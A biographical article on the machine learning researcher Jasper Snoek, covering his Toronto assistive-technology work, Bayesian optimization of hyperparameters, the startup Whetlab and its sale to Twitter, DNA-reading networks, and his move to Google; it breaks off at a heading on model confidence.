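# Jasper Snoek: his career and research from Toronto and Whetlab to Google DeepMind

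## Who is Jasper Snoek, and how did he come to machine learning?

Jasper Snoek is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. His earlier work was mainly on Bayesian optimization, a statistical way of searching for the best settings of a process when each trial takes a lot of time or money. In a 2012 paper with Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams, he helped make the method practical for tuning learning algorithms. His later work is mainly on how far one can trust a neural network's confidence in its predictions. On the social network Bluesky, Snoek calls himself a "pragmatic Bayesian". A Bayesian represents what is unknown with probabilities and revises them as data come in.

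He took his first degree at the University of Toronto, whose page *Jasper Snoek* lists him as a 2005 graduate of Innis College, and stayed for a doctorate in machine learning. He finished it in 2013, according to Google Research's *Jasper Snoek* page and the library record of his thesis, *Bayesian Optimization and Semiparametric Models with Applications to Assistive Technology*, though the computer science bibliography dblp lists the thesis under 2014. He then held two postdoctoral posts, one at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov and the other under Adams at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. At Harvard he also began to work on genomics. Snoek told RE-WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, that David Kelley, a postdoctoral researcher in stem cell biology, kept coming to the machine learning group's meetings, and that the two taught each other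 their subjects.

While at Harvard, Snoek co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup that Twitter bought in 2015. He then joined Google Brain, a research group that is now part of Google DeepMind. *Snoek, Jasper*, his page in the ML Anthology index of machine learning papers, lists 35 publications between 2010 and 2025.

### Hinton's class, and a first subject

Snoek had always expected to make a career in computer science, according to an interview quoted in the University of Toronto's *Twitter buys Whetlab, artificial intelligence and machine learning startup* (2015). He had not planned to go to graduate school, but he told RE-WORK that an undergraduate course called "Introduction to Machine Learning and Neural Networks" changed his mind. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit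 a set of examples. Snoek recalled that much of the field had little interest in such networks then, but the course was taught by Hinton, one of their pioneers, whose enthusiasm left Snoek "hooked".

Even so, his first research was on assistive technology, equipment that helps elderly and disabled people stay independent. In the interview he mentioned wheelchairs that avoid collisions. His papers from those years were on stairs and bathroom taps, and later on rehabilitation.

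The work on stairs came first. In *Automated Detection of Unusual Events on Stairs* (2006), Snoek, Hoey and colleagues wanted to help biomedical researchers who study why people fall. Such accidents are rarely caught on camera. By an estimate that the paper cites, someone on a public staircase slips or stumbles without falling once in 2,222 uses, and has a minor accident such as a fall once in 63,000. Researchers therefore have to watch a lot of uneventful video, and the team designed a program to discard most of it. The program separated the person from the background, measured how that part of the image moved from frame to frame, and divided each descent into single steps. The team then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that pass through unobserved states, to normal steps only. The program flagged any new step whose probability under this model was too low.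 The team set the threshold by counting a missed accident as three times as bad as a false alarm.

Three people tested the system on four stairs in the laboratory, missing steps on purpose. When the training data included the person on the stairs, the program missed 1% of the unusual events and raised false alarms on 22% of the normal ones. When it didn't, as would be the case on any real staircase, the figures rose to 6% and 35%. With one slip in 2,222 uses, a false alarm rate of 35% means several hundred false alarms for every real slip. The program could shorten the search, but someone would still have had a lot of footage to watch.

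Snoek, Hoey and colleagues (2009), now including the rehabilitation engineer Alex Mihailidis, added tracking of both feet in a journal version, also titled *Automated detection of unusual events on stairs*. A poster from the same year, *An Automated Tool for Detecting and Preventing Unsafe Stair Use* (Snoek, Hoey and Mihailidis, 2009), reported that the system correctly classified 93.49% of descents by people it had no prior data on. The five subjects were again acting out their slips, and the group planned to install the system in public spaces next. In *Online Quality Assessment*, Paiement and colleagues (2014) called the work the closest to their own method for judging how well people move.

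At Toronto's Intelligent Assistive Technology and Systems Lab, Snoek and Mihailidis also worked on handwashing by people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Water Flow Detection in a Handwashing Task*, Taati, Snoek and colleagues (2010) explain that people with the disease often cannot complete a task even though they can still manage its individual steps. A well-timed reminder, or a tap that is easier to use, may therefore let them wash their hands without a caregiver. Timing the reminder requires knowing what stage the person has reached, including whether the water is running. The group found that sound and video together detected running water better than either alone.

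In *Automatic Segmentation of Video to Aid the Study of Faucet Usability*, Snoek, Taati and colleagues (2010) combined water detection with hand tracking and measurements of movement. Their program assigned each video frame to one of five states of the handwashing task and was right for 93.58% of frames. The subjects were the technology's intended users, older adults with Alzheimer's disease, using several kinds of tap. A year later, in *Towards Aging-in-Place*, Taati, Snoek and Mihailidis (2011) looked for moments when a person with dementia struggled with the tap, so that designers could compare taps. Their method segmented the video less accurately, at 88.1%, but could still estimate which design was easier to operate.

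### The thesis

Meanwhile, he had become interested in the methods themselves. He told RE-WORK that there was excitement about machine learning in the department, and he started to write papers on the connections between neural networks and certain statistical models. His thesis covers both interests. Its abstract opens with the point that in assistive technology and health informatics, even a minor improvement from a better algorithm can have a major effect on people's lives. The title names two families of method, Bayesian optimization and semiparametric models. Three terms that recur throughout his career help in understanding them.

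A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the number of units in a neural network, that someone chooses before training a model and that training does not adjust.

A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions. It predicts a value for any untried input and estimates how uncertain that value is. Given temperatures at noon and two o'clock, it might predict the temperature at one o'clock to within a degree, but the temperature at midnight only to within ten degrees.

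Predictive uncertainty is the amount of doubt about a particular prediction from a model, usually expressed as a probability. A prediction of "bad posture" with a probability of 55% is far less certain than one with a probability of 99%.

The Gaussian process links the two halves of the thesis. In Bayesian optimization, it models how a system's error depends on its hyperparameters, and its predictive uncertainty helps determine which setting to try next. The other half combines it with a neural network to form a semiparametric model. The neural network is the parametric component, with a fixed number of adjustable values, and the Gaussian process is the nonparametric component, which keeps the training data as part of the model. A semiparametric model tends to have more hyperparameters than either component alone, which makes a good tuning method useful.

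### Steering an autoencoder

Snoek, Adams and Larochelle (2012) built a model of this sort in *Nonparametric Guidance of Autoencoder Representations using Label Information*. By then Adams was at Harvard and Larochelle was at the University of Sherbrooke, but both had been postdoctoral researchers with Hinton.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, a list of numbers in the network's hidden layer, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. A constraint, such as a code shorter than the input or noise added to the input, prevents plain copying, so the code has to capture the main ways the examples vary. Training needs no labels, and a classifier often does better with the codes than with the raw data.

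But the main variation in the data may have nothing to do with the task. In photographs of toys, a change of lighting can alter the pixels more than swapping one toy for another. To address this, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed in 2007 attaching a simple classifier to the code and training the two together. Snoek and colleagues saw a drawback in this method. At each step of training, the code is adjusted to suit the current classifier, even if a very different classifier would allow a better code, and the researchers discard the classifier afterwards.

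They required only that some smooth function from codes to labels should exist. A Gaussian process takes the place of the classifier and averages over all such functions, so training never has to settle on one. The quantity to minimize is

(1 − α) · L_auto + α · L_GP

where L_auto is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the labels. For each label, L_GP contains the expression ln |K| + zᵀK⁻¹z. Here z lists the label's values across the training examples, and K is a matrix of the similarities between their codes, with an allowance for noise. The first term is small when all the codes lie close together, while the second is small when examples with different labels lie apart. Minimizing the sum gathers each class into a cluster of its own. The computing cost of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so on larger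 data sets the team trained in batches of 350. In use the Gaussian process drops out altogether, leaving a fast encoder with an ordinary classifier on top.

The team tried the method on four data sets. They used the first, simulated measurements of oil flow, to find out where any benefit came from. With only 100 training examples, guidance by a Gaussian process led to fewer errors than guidance by a classifier. This held even when the Gaussian process could represent only linear functions, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the averaging rather than from a more flexible function.

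The next two were standard tests of image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. NORB contains stereo photographs of fifty toys in five categories, taken under varying light and from many angles.

| Test | Accuracy without guidance | Accuracy with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole images | 46.91% | 56.75% |
| CIFAR-10, large patches | 63.20% | 65.71% |
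| CIFAR-10, small patches (convolutional) | 73.52% | 75.82% |
| NORB | 92.75% | 94.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the guidance helped every time but didn't set a record, because a clustering method had already reached 77.9%. Too much guidance hurt performance, and with α at 1 the network for whole images scored 45.45%, worse than with no guidance. The best value of α differed between set-ups.

The more interesting result came from NORB, where the team reserved half of the 2,400 hidden units for the toy's category and divided the rest among lighting, camera height and viewing angle, with a separate Gaussian process for each. They could choose a periodic one for the viewing angle, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. A classifier given only the category half still reached 94.02% accuracy, so most of the irrelevant variation had ended up in the other half. With the same division but conventional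 parametric guidance, accuracy fell to 85.97%, well below that of the plain autoencoder.

With the last data set, Snoek returned to assistive technology. Toronto researchers had developed a robotic arm that leads patients through repetitive reaching exercises, because there are too few therapists to do so. Such a system has to detect when a patient compensates for limited movement with bad posture. Snoek had worked on this detection with Taati, Mihailidis and others, using a Kinect depth camera to record seven joint angles of the upper body. Their data consisted of 23,782 frames of seven users in good posture and in four common kinds of bad posture.

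The model for this task had four hyperparameters: two weights, the number of hidden units, and the number of dimensions in which the Gaussian process operated. For the oil data, the team had tried all 121 combinations of the two weights in steps of 0.1. For the posture data, they used Bayesian optimization to choose all four hyperparameters, and it found the best setting on the twelfth of 37 trials. The resulting classifier labelled 91.7% of frames correctly, against 85.9% for the best earlier method. Seven users is a small sample, however, and some of the improvement came from the tuning. Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, reached 86.1% with settings chosen by Bayesian optimization, about the same as the earlier method. The guided autoencoder added the remaining 5.6 points.

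## How did he help turn the tuning of algorithms into a statistical problem?

In 2012, the year they tuned their posture classifier with Bayesian optimization, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams also published a paper on the method, *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*. It started from the common complaint that finding good hyperparameters often took an expert's experience, rules of thumb or brute force. Brute force usually meant grid search, in which a program tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter. Five values for each of nine hyperparameters give nearly two million combinations, and a single trial can take hours.

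The team treated tuning as a problem of inference. A model's error on held-out data is a function of its hyperparameters. Nobody can write down a formula for this function, so the only way to find its value at a given setting is to train the model and measure the error. After a few trials, choosing the next setting becomes a statistical problem of estimating the error at untried settings from the results so far.

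### Expected improvement

In Bayesian optimization, a program fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses its predictions to score candidate settings. It then trains the model being tuned with the highest-scoring setting, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. Scoring the candidates usually takes far less computing than a training run.

The score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial should beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. When the aim is a low error, the formula is

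EI = (best − mean) · Φ(z) + sd · φ(z), with z = (best − mean) / sd

Here "mean" is the error that the Gaussian process predicts for the candidate, and "sd" is the standard deviation of that prediction. Φ(z) is the probability that the candidate beats the best result so far, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first term is larger for candidates with a low predicted error, and the second is larger for candidates whose error is very uncertain.

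In an invented example, the best error so far is 0.20 and there are two candidates.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of beating 0.20 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 84% | 0.011 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.015 |

The sum is 0.01 × 0.841 + 0.01 × 0.242, or about 0.011, for A and −0.01 × 0.421 + 0.05 × 0.391, or about 0.015, for B. The program therefore tries B first, although B's predicted error is higher than the lowest error so far. A would probably lower the error slightly, but B could lower it much more, and a bad result from B would waste only one trial.

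### What the 2012 paper added

The method was already decades old. In their survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) trace Bayesian optimization to the work of Jonas Mockus in the 1970s, and expected improvement to a paper he published with two colleagues in 1978. Others had also applied the method to learning algorithms before Snoek's team did. In 2011, James Bergstra and colleagues tuned hyperparameters with Gaussian processes and proposed a rival model, the tree Parzen estimator (TPE). Frank Hutter and colleagues had built a similar tuner, SMAC, on random forests. The survey credits these two papers and the 2012 paper by Snoek's team with drawing attention to the approach. The 2012 paper's own contribution was to work out the details that had kept the method from wide use.

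One of them was the kernel, the rule by which a Gaussian process decides how closely the errors at two settings should agree. The default choice, the squared exponential, assumes a function far smoother than real tuning problems produce. The team replaced it with the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

k(r) = θ₀ · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r)

where r is the distance between the two settings and θ₀ sets the overall scale. Functions drawn from this model are twice differentiable but can bend more sharply than the squared exponential allows.

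A Gaussian process also has its own settings. To tune D hyperparameters, it needs D + 3 settings: a length scale for each hyperparameter, which sets how far it must move before the error changes much, plus the overall scale, the noise level and an average. Most researchers used the single most likely set of values. But after five trials, very different values may fit the data about equally well, and using only one set makes the program underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions. The team drew many plausible sets of values and averaged the expected improvement over them.

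The other two additions concerned time. Some settings train much faster than others, so the team fitted a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the training time and ranked candidates by expected improvement per second. If B in the example takes three times as long as A, its score per unit of time falls to about 0.005, and the program tries A first. The last addition let several trials run at once. A program that ignored unfinished trials would propose the same setting again, so the team's version draws plausible results for them from the Gaussian process, computes the expected improvement under each set of results and averages them.

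### Against a human expert

The team tested the method on problems that other researchers had already tuned. One was a model that sorts documents by topic. Its creators had tried a grid of 288 combinations. On the team's 250,000 Wikipedia articles, each trial took five to ten hours, or 60 to 120 days of processor time for the whole grid. Bayesian optimization, which could choose values between the grid points, found a better setting in a fraction of the trials. On another problem, finding patterns in DNA sequences, ranking settings by improvement per second took more trials than the plain version but less time, because the program learned to stop training runs early while it explored the other settings.

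The best-known result came from CIFAR-10, the set of small colour pictures that the team had also used for the autoencoder. The program tuned nine hyperparameters of a convolutional network, a neural network that searches every part of an image for the same patterns. Alex Krizhevsky, an expert, had tuned the network by hand to an error of 18%, which matched the best published result. The program reduced the error to 14.98%. The published version of *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* adds a second comparison, in which the training data also included shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. The error fell from 11% to 9.5%, the lowest that the team knew of on this test.

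The program also chose settings unlike the expert's, including a learning rate about a hundred times smaller. This suggests that the expert had been searching in the wrong region and that further small adjustments wouldn't have matched the program's result. Still, the comparison involved only one expert and one network. The paper doesn't report how many trials Krizhevsky ran, and the CIFAR-10 experiment didn't include a random search for comparison.

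### Four limits, and a fifth

Over the next two years Snoek and Adams worked on the method's limitations, mostly with Kevin Swersky of the University of Toronto. The 2012 method couldn't use results from earlier data sets when tuning on a new one. In *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2013), Swersky, Snoek and Adams extended it to learn how similar two tuning problems are and reuse results from the first. The extended method could also save computation by trying out settings on a small part of a large data set.

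A standard Gaussian process also assumes that the error varies equally fast everywhere. In practice, the error tends to change little across a wide range of bad settings but sharply near the best one. In *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* (2014), Snoek, Swersky and colleagues had the program learn how to stretch and compress each hyperparameter's scale, which researchers had done by hand with logarithms. On a standard logistic regression problem, the new version reached a lower error in 40 trials than the old one did in 100.

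Some settings produce no usable result. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014), Gelbart, Snoek and Adams had the program learn where such failures occur and multiply each setting's expected improvement by its probability of being valid.

The method also had to train every model to the end before judging it, although human experts can often tell early that a run is going badly. In *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014) predicted a model's final error from the first part of its training curve, assuming that the error decays roughly exponentially. The program could then pause a run, start another and return to the first if it looked promising again.

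The fifth limit was the amount of computation a Gaussian process needs, which had already led the team to train the guided autoencoder in batches. The method inverts a matrix with one row for every past trial, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, so ten times as many trials takes a thousand times as much computing. This hardly matters with 50 trials, but it rules out using thousands.

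### The Bayesian last layer

In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and named the method DNGO. Expected improvement needs both a predicted error and a standard deviation, but an ordinary network predicts only the error. A fully Bayesian network would supply both by keeping a probability distribution over all its weights, the strengths of its connections, but this would take a great deal of computation. To reduce it, the team applied the Bayesian treatment only to the last layer.

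They first trained an ordinary network, with three hidden layers of about 50 units each, to predict the error from the hyperparameters. Then they removed its output layer. What remained turned any setting x into a list of about 50 numbers, φ(x), and from these numbers they predicted the error by Bayesian linear regression. This method keeps a distribution over the weights of the final step, so it gives both a mean and a variance:

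mean = mᵀφ(x) + η(x)

variance = φ(x)ᵀK⁻¹φ(x) + 1/β, with K = βΦᵀΦ + αI

The list m holds the average weights, and η(x) is a bowl-shaped function expressing a prior belief that the best setting lies well inside the search range. Φ stacks the lists φ(x) from all past trials, 1/β is the variance of the noise, and α controls how far the weights can be from zero. K is the only matrix to invert, and it has about 50 rows regardless of the number of trials. New trials only add terms to ΦᵀΦ, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of trials.

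The drawback is that the method uses a single best guess for everything below the last layer and ignores uncertainty about that part of the network. The uncertainty estimates also depended on the network's design. With rectified linear units, the most common kind in deep networks, the standard deviations could become so large that the search explored too much. The team switched to tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. They chose the layer sizes with Gaussian-process Bayesian optimization, using Spearmint, the software from the 2012 work. On five standard problems, the finished method did about as well as the Gaussian process with input warping. It beat TPE and SMAC on four of them and roughly tied on the fifth.

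The larger experiments depended on running many trials at once. In one, the team tuned 11 hyperparameters of a model that writes captions for photographs. A trial took 26.6 hours on average, but by running 300 to 800 in parallel, the team completed about 2,500 in less than a week. The best model scored 25.1 on BLEU, a measure of how well the captions match human ones, compared with 24.3 for the same kind of model tuned by an expert. Combining the three best models raised the score to 26.7. In another experiment, the team tuned a generic convolutional network, which reached an error of 6.37% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier result in the team's comparison was 7.25%. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with a hundred classes, the network's error was 27.4%, compared with an earlier best of 33.71%.

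### Would random search have done as well?

At 26.6 hours per trial, a machine can finish only about six a week. Most of the 2,500 captioning trials therefore started before many of the others had ended, so the program had few chances to use their results. The published comparison was with other researchers' models, so it doesn't show how well 2,500 random settings would have done.

The main practical objection to Bayesian optimization is that random search needs no model and its trials don't have to wait for one another. Random search does not learn from earlier trials, but anyone with spare machines can make up for that by running more of them. Franceschi and colleagues partly agree. They call the difficulty of running trials in parallel possibly the biggest practical limitation of simple model-based methods, and they consider random search valuable where many machines are available. They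 also describe successive halving, which greatly reduces the computation random search needs. It gives many random settings a little training, keeps the best half or third, gives those more training and repeats. In published tests it has outperformed Bayesian optimization that trains every model in full, though it can discard a good setting that improves slowly at first.

The most direct reply came from a public contest, the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge. In *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report that 65 teams submitted programs, which the organizers ran on 60 hidden tuning problems. Each program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. A program scored 0 if it did no better on average than one random guess, and 100 if it found the best known setting every time.

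| Method | Score | Random trials needed to match it | Ratio to the 128 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO, the best ready-made package | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| GPyOpt, a Gaussian process with expected improvement | 85.4 | 978 | 8 |
| Hyperopt, which uses TPE | 82.4 | 477 | 4 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and each of the top 20 used a model of past results to choose new trials. But how much more computing random search needs to catch up depends heavily on the method it is compared with. GPyOpt is the entry in the table closest to the 2012 method, and someone with eight times as many machines could have matched it using random search. The winners did far better by combining several methods. The team in second place took half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another free package,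 and scored 92.9, well above what either scored alone.

The organizers had set out to show that Bayesian optimization was superior, and one of them worked for a company that sold it. The hidden problems and the single final run leave little room for bias in the ranking, but the choice of problems matters more. The models were small enough to tune within 30 minutes, and the rules allowed no early stopping, so the contest couldn't test the case for successive halving. The contest is good evidence that a model of past results helps when trials are few and each must run to the end, but much weaker evidence about what works in a laboratory that can stop bad runs early on thousands of machines.

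### Tuning practice since then

Researchers were slow to adopt Bayesian optimization. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of authors at two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which at least 80% of papers involved tuning but only 6% or 7% used anything beyond manual, grid or random search. Industry adopted it more readily. Google and Amazon built tuning services, and DeepMind used it on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2024, Franceschi and colleagues described tuning as in some respects a mature field, with several families of method and well-developed software. They still count Gaussian processes among the standard tools, but note that these become impractical after a few thousand trials and work poorly with settings that are categories or that matter only in combination with others. For very large models, one line of research avoids repeated full-scale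 training by tuning a small model and transferring its settings to the large one.

More recently, researchers have started using language models to tune algorithms. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduced LLMTuna, which keeps the loop of suggesting a setting and observing the result but uses a language model to choose the next setting. The model reads the past results and can also read the training code, which gives it information that a Gaussian process lacks.

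Such knowledge wasn't enough on its own in a comparison from March 2026. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues gave nine methods 24 hours each to tune a small language model, and measured error in bits per byte. The hand-chosen starting settings scored about 0.991. Random search lowered this to 0.9873 and TPE, by then 15 years old, to 0.9768. Language models tuning the same 14 hyperparameters did worse than TPE, partly because they kept proposing settings that ran out of memory. Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the training code, came close to TPE at 0.9770. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which the same model could override a classical optimizer's proposals on 30% of trials. The study included no Gaussian-process method, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

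## What was Whetlab, and how did he get from there to Google?

Whetlab offered Bayesian optimization as an online service, so that engineers could tune a system without knowing the statistics behind the method. Kevin Swersky recalled in an interview with Lyle (2021) for *Alumni advice and artificial intelligence* that the five founders met in Boston one weekend in 2014 and started the company there. *Machine-learning startup acquired by Twitter* (Harvard Office of Technology Development, 2015) dates the company's formation to March 2014, 15 months before the sale. Adams's *Vita* lists him as co-founder and chief executive from 2013, so some preparation probably came before the company formally existed.

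Four of the founders, Adams, Larochelle, Snoek and Swersky, had already worked together on Bayesian optimization. Swersky was still a doctoral student in Toronto under Richard Zemel. The fifth founder, Alex Wiltschko, was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School who used computer vision to analyse animal behaviour. Adams said that his group had built the tool for its own research and hadn't expected so much outside interest.

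Harvard and the University of Toronto were also involved in the company. Harvard's technology office, which patents and licenses the university's inventions, had worked with Adams's team since 2012. It protected the intellectual property, licensed the technology to the founders, found them advisers and introduced them to investors. Toronto's equivalent, the Innovations & Partnerships Office, helped to arrange the later deal with Twitter. Harvard credited Adams with leading the work, while Donna Shukaris of the Toronto office said that the technology built on statistical methods developed at Toronto and that Zemel had refined some of it. Both accounts are fair, since Snoek was finishing his doctorate in Toronto when he wrote the 2012 paper with Adams and Larochelle.

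### What a customer did

In the instructions for its Python client, the small program that connected a customer's code to the service, Whetlab used the word "tool" for whatever the customer wanted to improve. A tool could be a learning algorithm, a file compression program, a manufacturing process or even a recipe, as long as it had a few adjustable settings that affected the result.

Suppose a baker wants better biscuits. The baker lists the settings to adjust, such as oven temperature, baking time and amount of sugar, and Whetlab suggests a value for each. The baker bakes a batch, scores it out of ten and reports the score. Whetlab adds the result to its data and suggests new values, and the process repeats until the baker is satisfied. An engineer tuning a neural network would follow the same steps, but would do a training run instead of baking a batch and report an error rate as the score.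 Since customers ran the tests themselves, the service could work from the settings and scores without their data or code.

On its technology page, which the news site VentureBeat excerpted, Whetlab promised that a customer's own engineers could have the latest deep learning techniques running in days instead of months or years. It also wrote that its technology had "repeatedly outperformed the top machine learning researchers" at configuring systems for image recognition, speech processing and computational biology. The CIFAR-10 result supports the claim about images, although that comparison was with a single expert. Customers still had to decide which settings to vary and how to measure success, which takes some knowledge of the system.

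### Spearmint

Researchers could already use much of the same technology without Whetlab. Adams's Harvard group, HIPS, distributed Spearmint, the software from the 2012 work, and kept adding to it. According to its project page, the later version combined methods from the 2012 paper, Snoek's thesis and the papers on multi-task tuning, input warping and unknown constraints. Spearmint took more work to set up than an online service, because the user had to install a database, write a function that returned the quantity to minimize and list the settings in a configuration file.

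The licence for this version allowed only academic and non-commercial research. Anyone else could ask for a separate licence or use an older open-source version that Snoek kept in his own repository and the group described as somewhat outdated. The free software competed with Whetlab less than it might have, because businesses needed a separate licence to use the newest methods.

Some businesses used the older code instead. *AI's Very Disruptive Time* (Byrnes, 2016) reports that Netflix experimented with deep learning using an early open-source version of the technology, presumably Spearmint. Harvard researchers used the tool in work ranging from biomedical robots to chemistry.

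### The sale to Twitter

Twitter and Whetlab announced the sale on 17 June 2015 without disclosing the terms. Swersky told Lyle that for several months he had been flying to New York, Boston or San Francisco at a moment's notice, unable to tell anyone why. So the talks must have begun when the company was at most about a year old.

Whetlab had never opened its service to the general public. It stopped accepting sign-ups for its closed beta and shut the beta down on 15 July. Users could download their experiment data, and the company suggested Spearmint and its rivals SMAC and Hyperopt as replacements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter acquires Whetlab to accelerate its machine learning efforts* (2015).

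Whetlab gave only a general reason for the deal, writing that its technology could speed up Twitter's internal machine learning, and Twitter did not comment on its plans. Reporters guessed at more specific uses. AFP's *Twitter buys artificial intelligence group Whetlab* (2015) mentioned choosing the most relevant tweets and advertisements for each user and filtering spam. VentureBeat added fighting abuse and deciding which new features to build first. An unnamed source close to Twitter told VentureBeat that the company would run the technology as an internal service and was interested in the five founders for their expertise in deep learning.

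The source was right about the internal service. Swersky recalled that the team joined Cortex, Twitter's central deep learning group, integrated their technology there and used it to tune the company's machine learning systems. Some of the reporters' guesses were also good. Adams told the technology site Motherboard that the team had so far worked with the groups responsible for spam, abusive tweets and sexual content. He said Whetlab's technology was meant to improve those groups' methods, not replace them.

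In the same interview, Adams argued that people are very bad at tuning systems with more than about four settings, because they struggle to reason in more than three dimensions. The CIFAR-10 experiment, which had nine settings, fits his argument but doesn't establish that the limit is about four. Neither Adams nor Swersky said how much the tuning had improved Twitter's systems.

Twitter also used the technology outside machine learning. Much of its software ran on the Java virtual machine, a program that executes code written in Java and related languages. The virtual machine has many settings that affect how much computing power a service needs. *Performance tuning Twitter services with Graal and Machine Learning*, by the Twitter engineer Chris Thalinger, describes tuning a compiler that translates programs into machine instructions while they run. Whetlab, which kept its name inside the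 company, suggested settings, and a system called Autotune ran the experiments.

Snoek had joined Twitter by 9 July 2015, when his old research centre, the Harvard Center for Research on Computation and Society, congratulated him in *Postdoc Jasper Snoek joins Twitter*. Little is public about his projects there. The best clue is a patent filing published in December 2018, *Bayesian Optimization Techniques and Applications*, which lists Adams, Wiltschko, Swersky and Snoek as its authors. It covers a way of choosing settings for the Java virtual machine, so it probably came from their work at Twitter, though all four may have left by the time it was published.

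### Five founders at Google

Twitter kept the technology for longer than it kept the team. By the start of 2021, all five founders had moved on to Google.

Adams ran a group at Twitter called Advanced Technologies until 2016, then spent two years at Google Brain. He is now a professor at Princeton, where he started in 2017 by his own account and in 2018 according to Princeton University's *Ryan Adams*. Larochelle left Cortex to lead Google Brain's laboratory in Montreal, and is now scientific director of the research institute Mila, according to Mila's *Hugo Larochelle*. Swersky was at Google Research in Toronto when Lyle interviewed him.

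Wiltschko also went to Google Brain. According to CHIP's *Alex Wiltschko, PhD (Video Available)*, he began his research at Google in 2017. In Osmo's *Letter From The Founder*, he writes that after a year of pure computer science he started working on giving machines a sense of smell, and later founded Osmo to continue that work.

It is less clear when Snoek himself moved. His Google Research profile lists him at Google Brain in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but doesn't give a start date. The earliest firm evidence that he was at Google is an interview with RE-WORK before the October 2017 Deep Learning Summit in Montreal, where he was due to speak on deep learning and DNA. He therefore changed employers between July 2015 and October 2017. Adams moved in 2016, so it is plausible that Snoek moved around then too, but there is no evidence that they left together.

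Snoek told RE-WORK that he was still essentially an academic researcher, but with Google's resources and colleagues. He spent most of his time on hard problems in machine learning and liked to start from a practical need, either inside Google or in a field such as genomics. He also described himself as part of the link between the company and universities. In the previous six months he had reviewed papers for several conferences and journals. He had also served as an area chair, overseeing the review of a group of papers, for ICLR and NIPS, two of the field's main conferences.

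### Networks that read DNA

The genomics work continued the collaboration with David Kelley that Snoek had begun at Harvard.

Almost every cell in the body carries the same DNA, but a liver cell and a brain cell use different genes. One reason is that cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed. The proteins that switch genes on and off bind mainly to the open stretches, which differ between cell types. Laboratories can measure which stretches are open, and Kelley and Snoek wanted a neural network to predict those measurements from the DNA's sequence of four chemical letters alone.

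A convolutional network suits the task because it can search a DNA sequence for short patterns the same way it searches an image. The first layer learns to detect patterns of a few letters, many of which mark where a particular protein binds, and later layers learn which combinations matter. After training, a researcher can change one letter of the sequence and see how the prediction changes. This is useful in medicine because most genetic variants linked to common diseases lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to guess.

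Kelley, Snoek and the biologist John Rinn published the first version in 2016 as *Basset*. Their network took in 600 letters of DNA at a time and predicted whether that stretch would be open in each of 164 types of cell. It was more accurate than earlier methods, and the team then tested it on variants associated with disease. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers who find a link to a disease often can't tell which variant is responsible. The network predicted much larger effects for the variants most likely to be the cause than for their neighbours. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the likely causes were statistical estimates that hadn't been confirmed by experiments on each variant.

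A window of 600 letters is also too short for many purposes, since a stretch of DNA can influence a gene tens of thousands of letters away. In 2018 Kelley, Snoek and four colleagues published a successor, Basenji, which read about 131,000 letters at once. Some of its layers compared positions spaced further and further apart, which let it combine distant signals without an enormous number of connections. It predicted how active each gene was as well as which stretches were open. Its predicted effects of single-letter changes agreed well with variants already known to alter gene activity in people.

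In the RE-WORK interview, Snoek said that new experiments could measure gene activity separately in hundreds of thousands of cells, while older ones gave an average for a whole tissue. The new measurements were noisier and needed new methods, but choosing one was difficult because many machine learning papers "simply don't work as well as advertised". The team's original code for the DNA models was full of disabled lines left over from ideas that had each taken hours or days to test and had made no difference or made the results worse.

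## What has he worked on at Google, and what has he said about AI's risks?

At Google, Snoek came to work mainly on the confidence of neural networks. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and users tend to read the highest one as the model's confidence. They can rely on it only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

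Calibration often fails under dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. For example, a model for sorting photographs might be 85% confident on average and right 85% of the time. On blurred photographs, it might still be 85% confident on average but right only 60% of the time. Some loss of accuracy is expected, since blur removes information. The danger is that the model's confidence doesn't fall too, so users get no warning.

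### Testing confidence under shift

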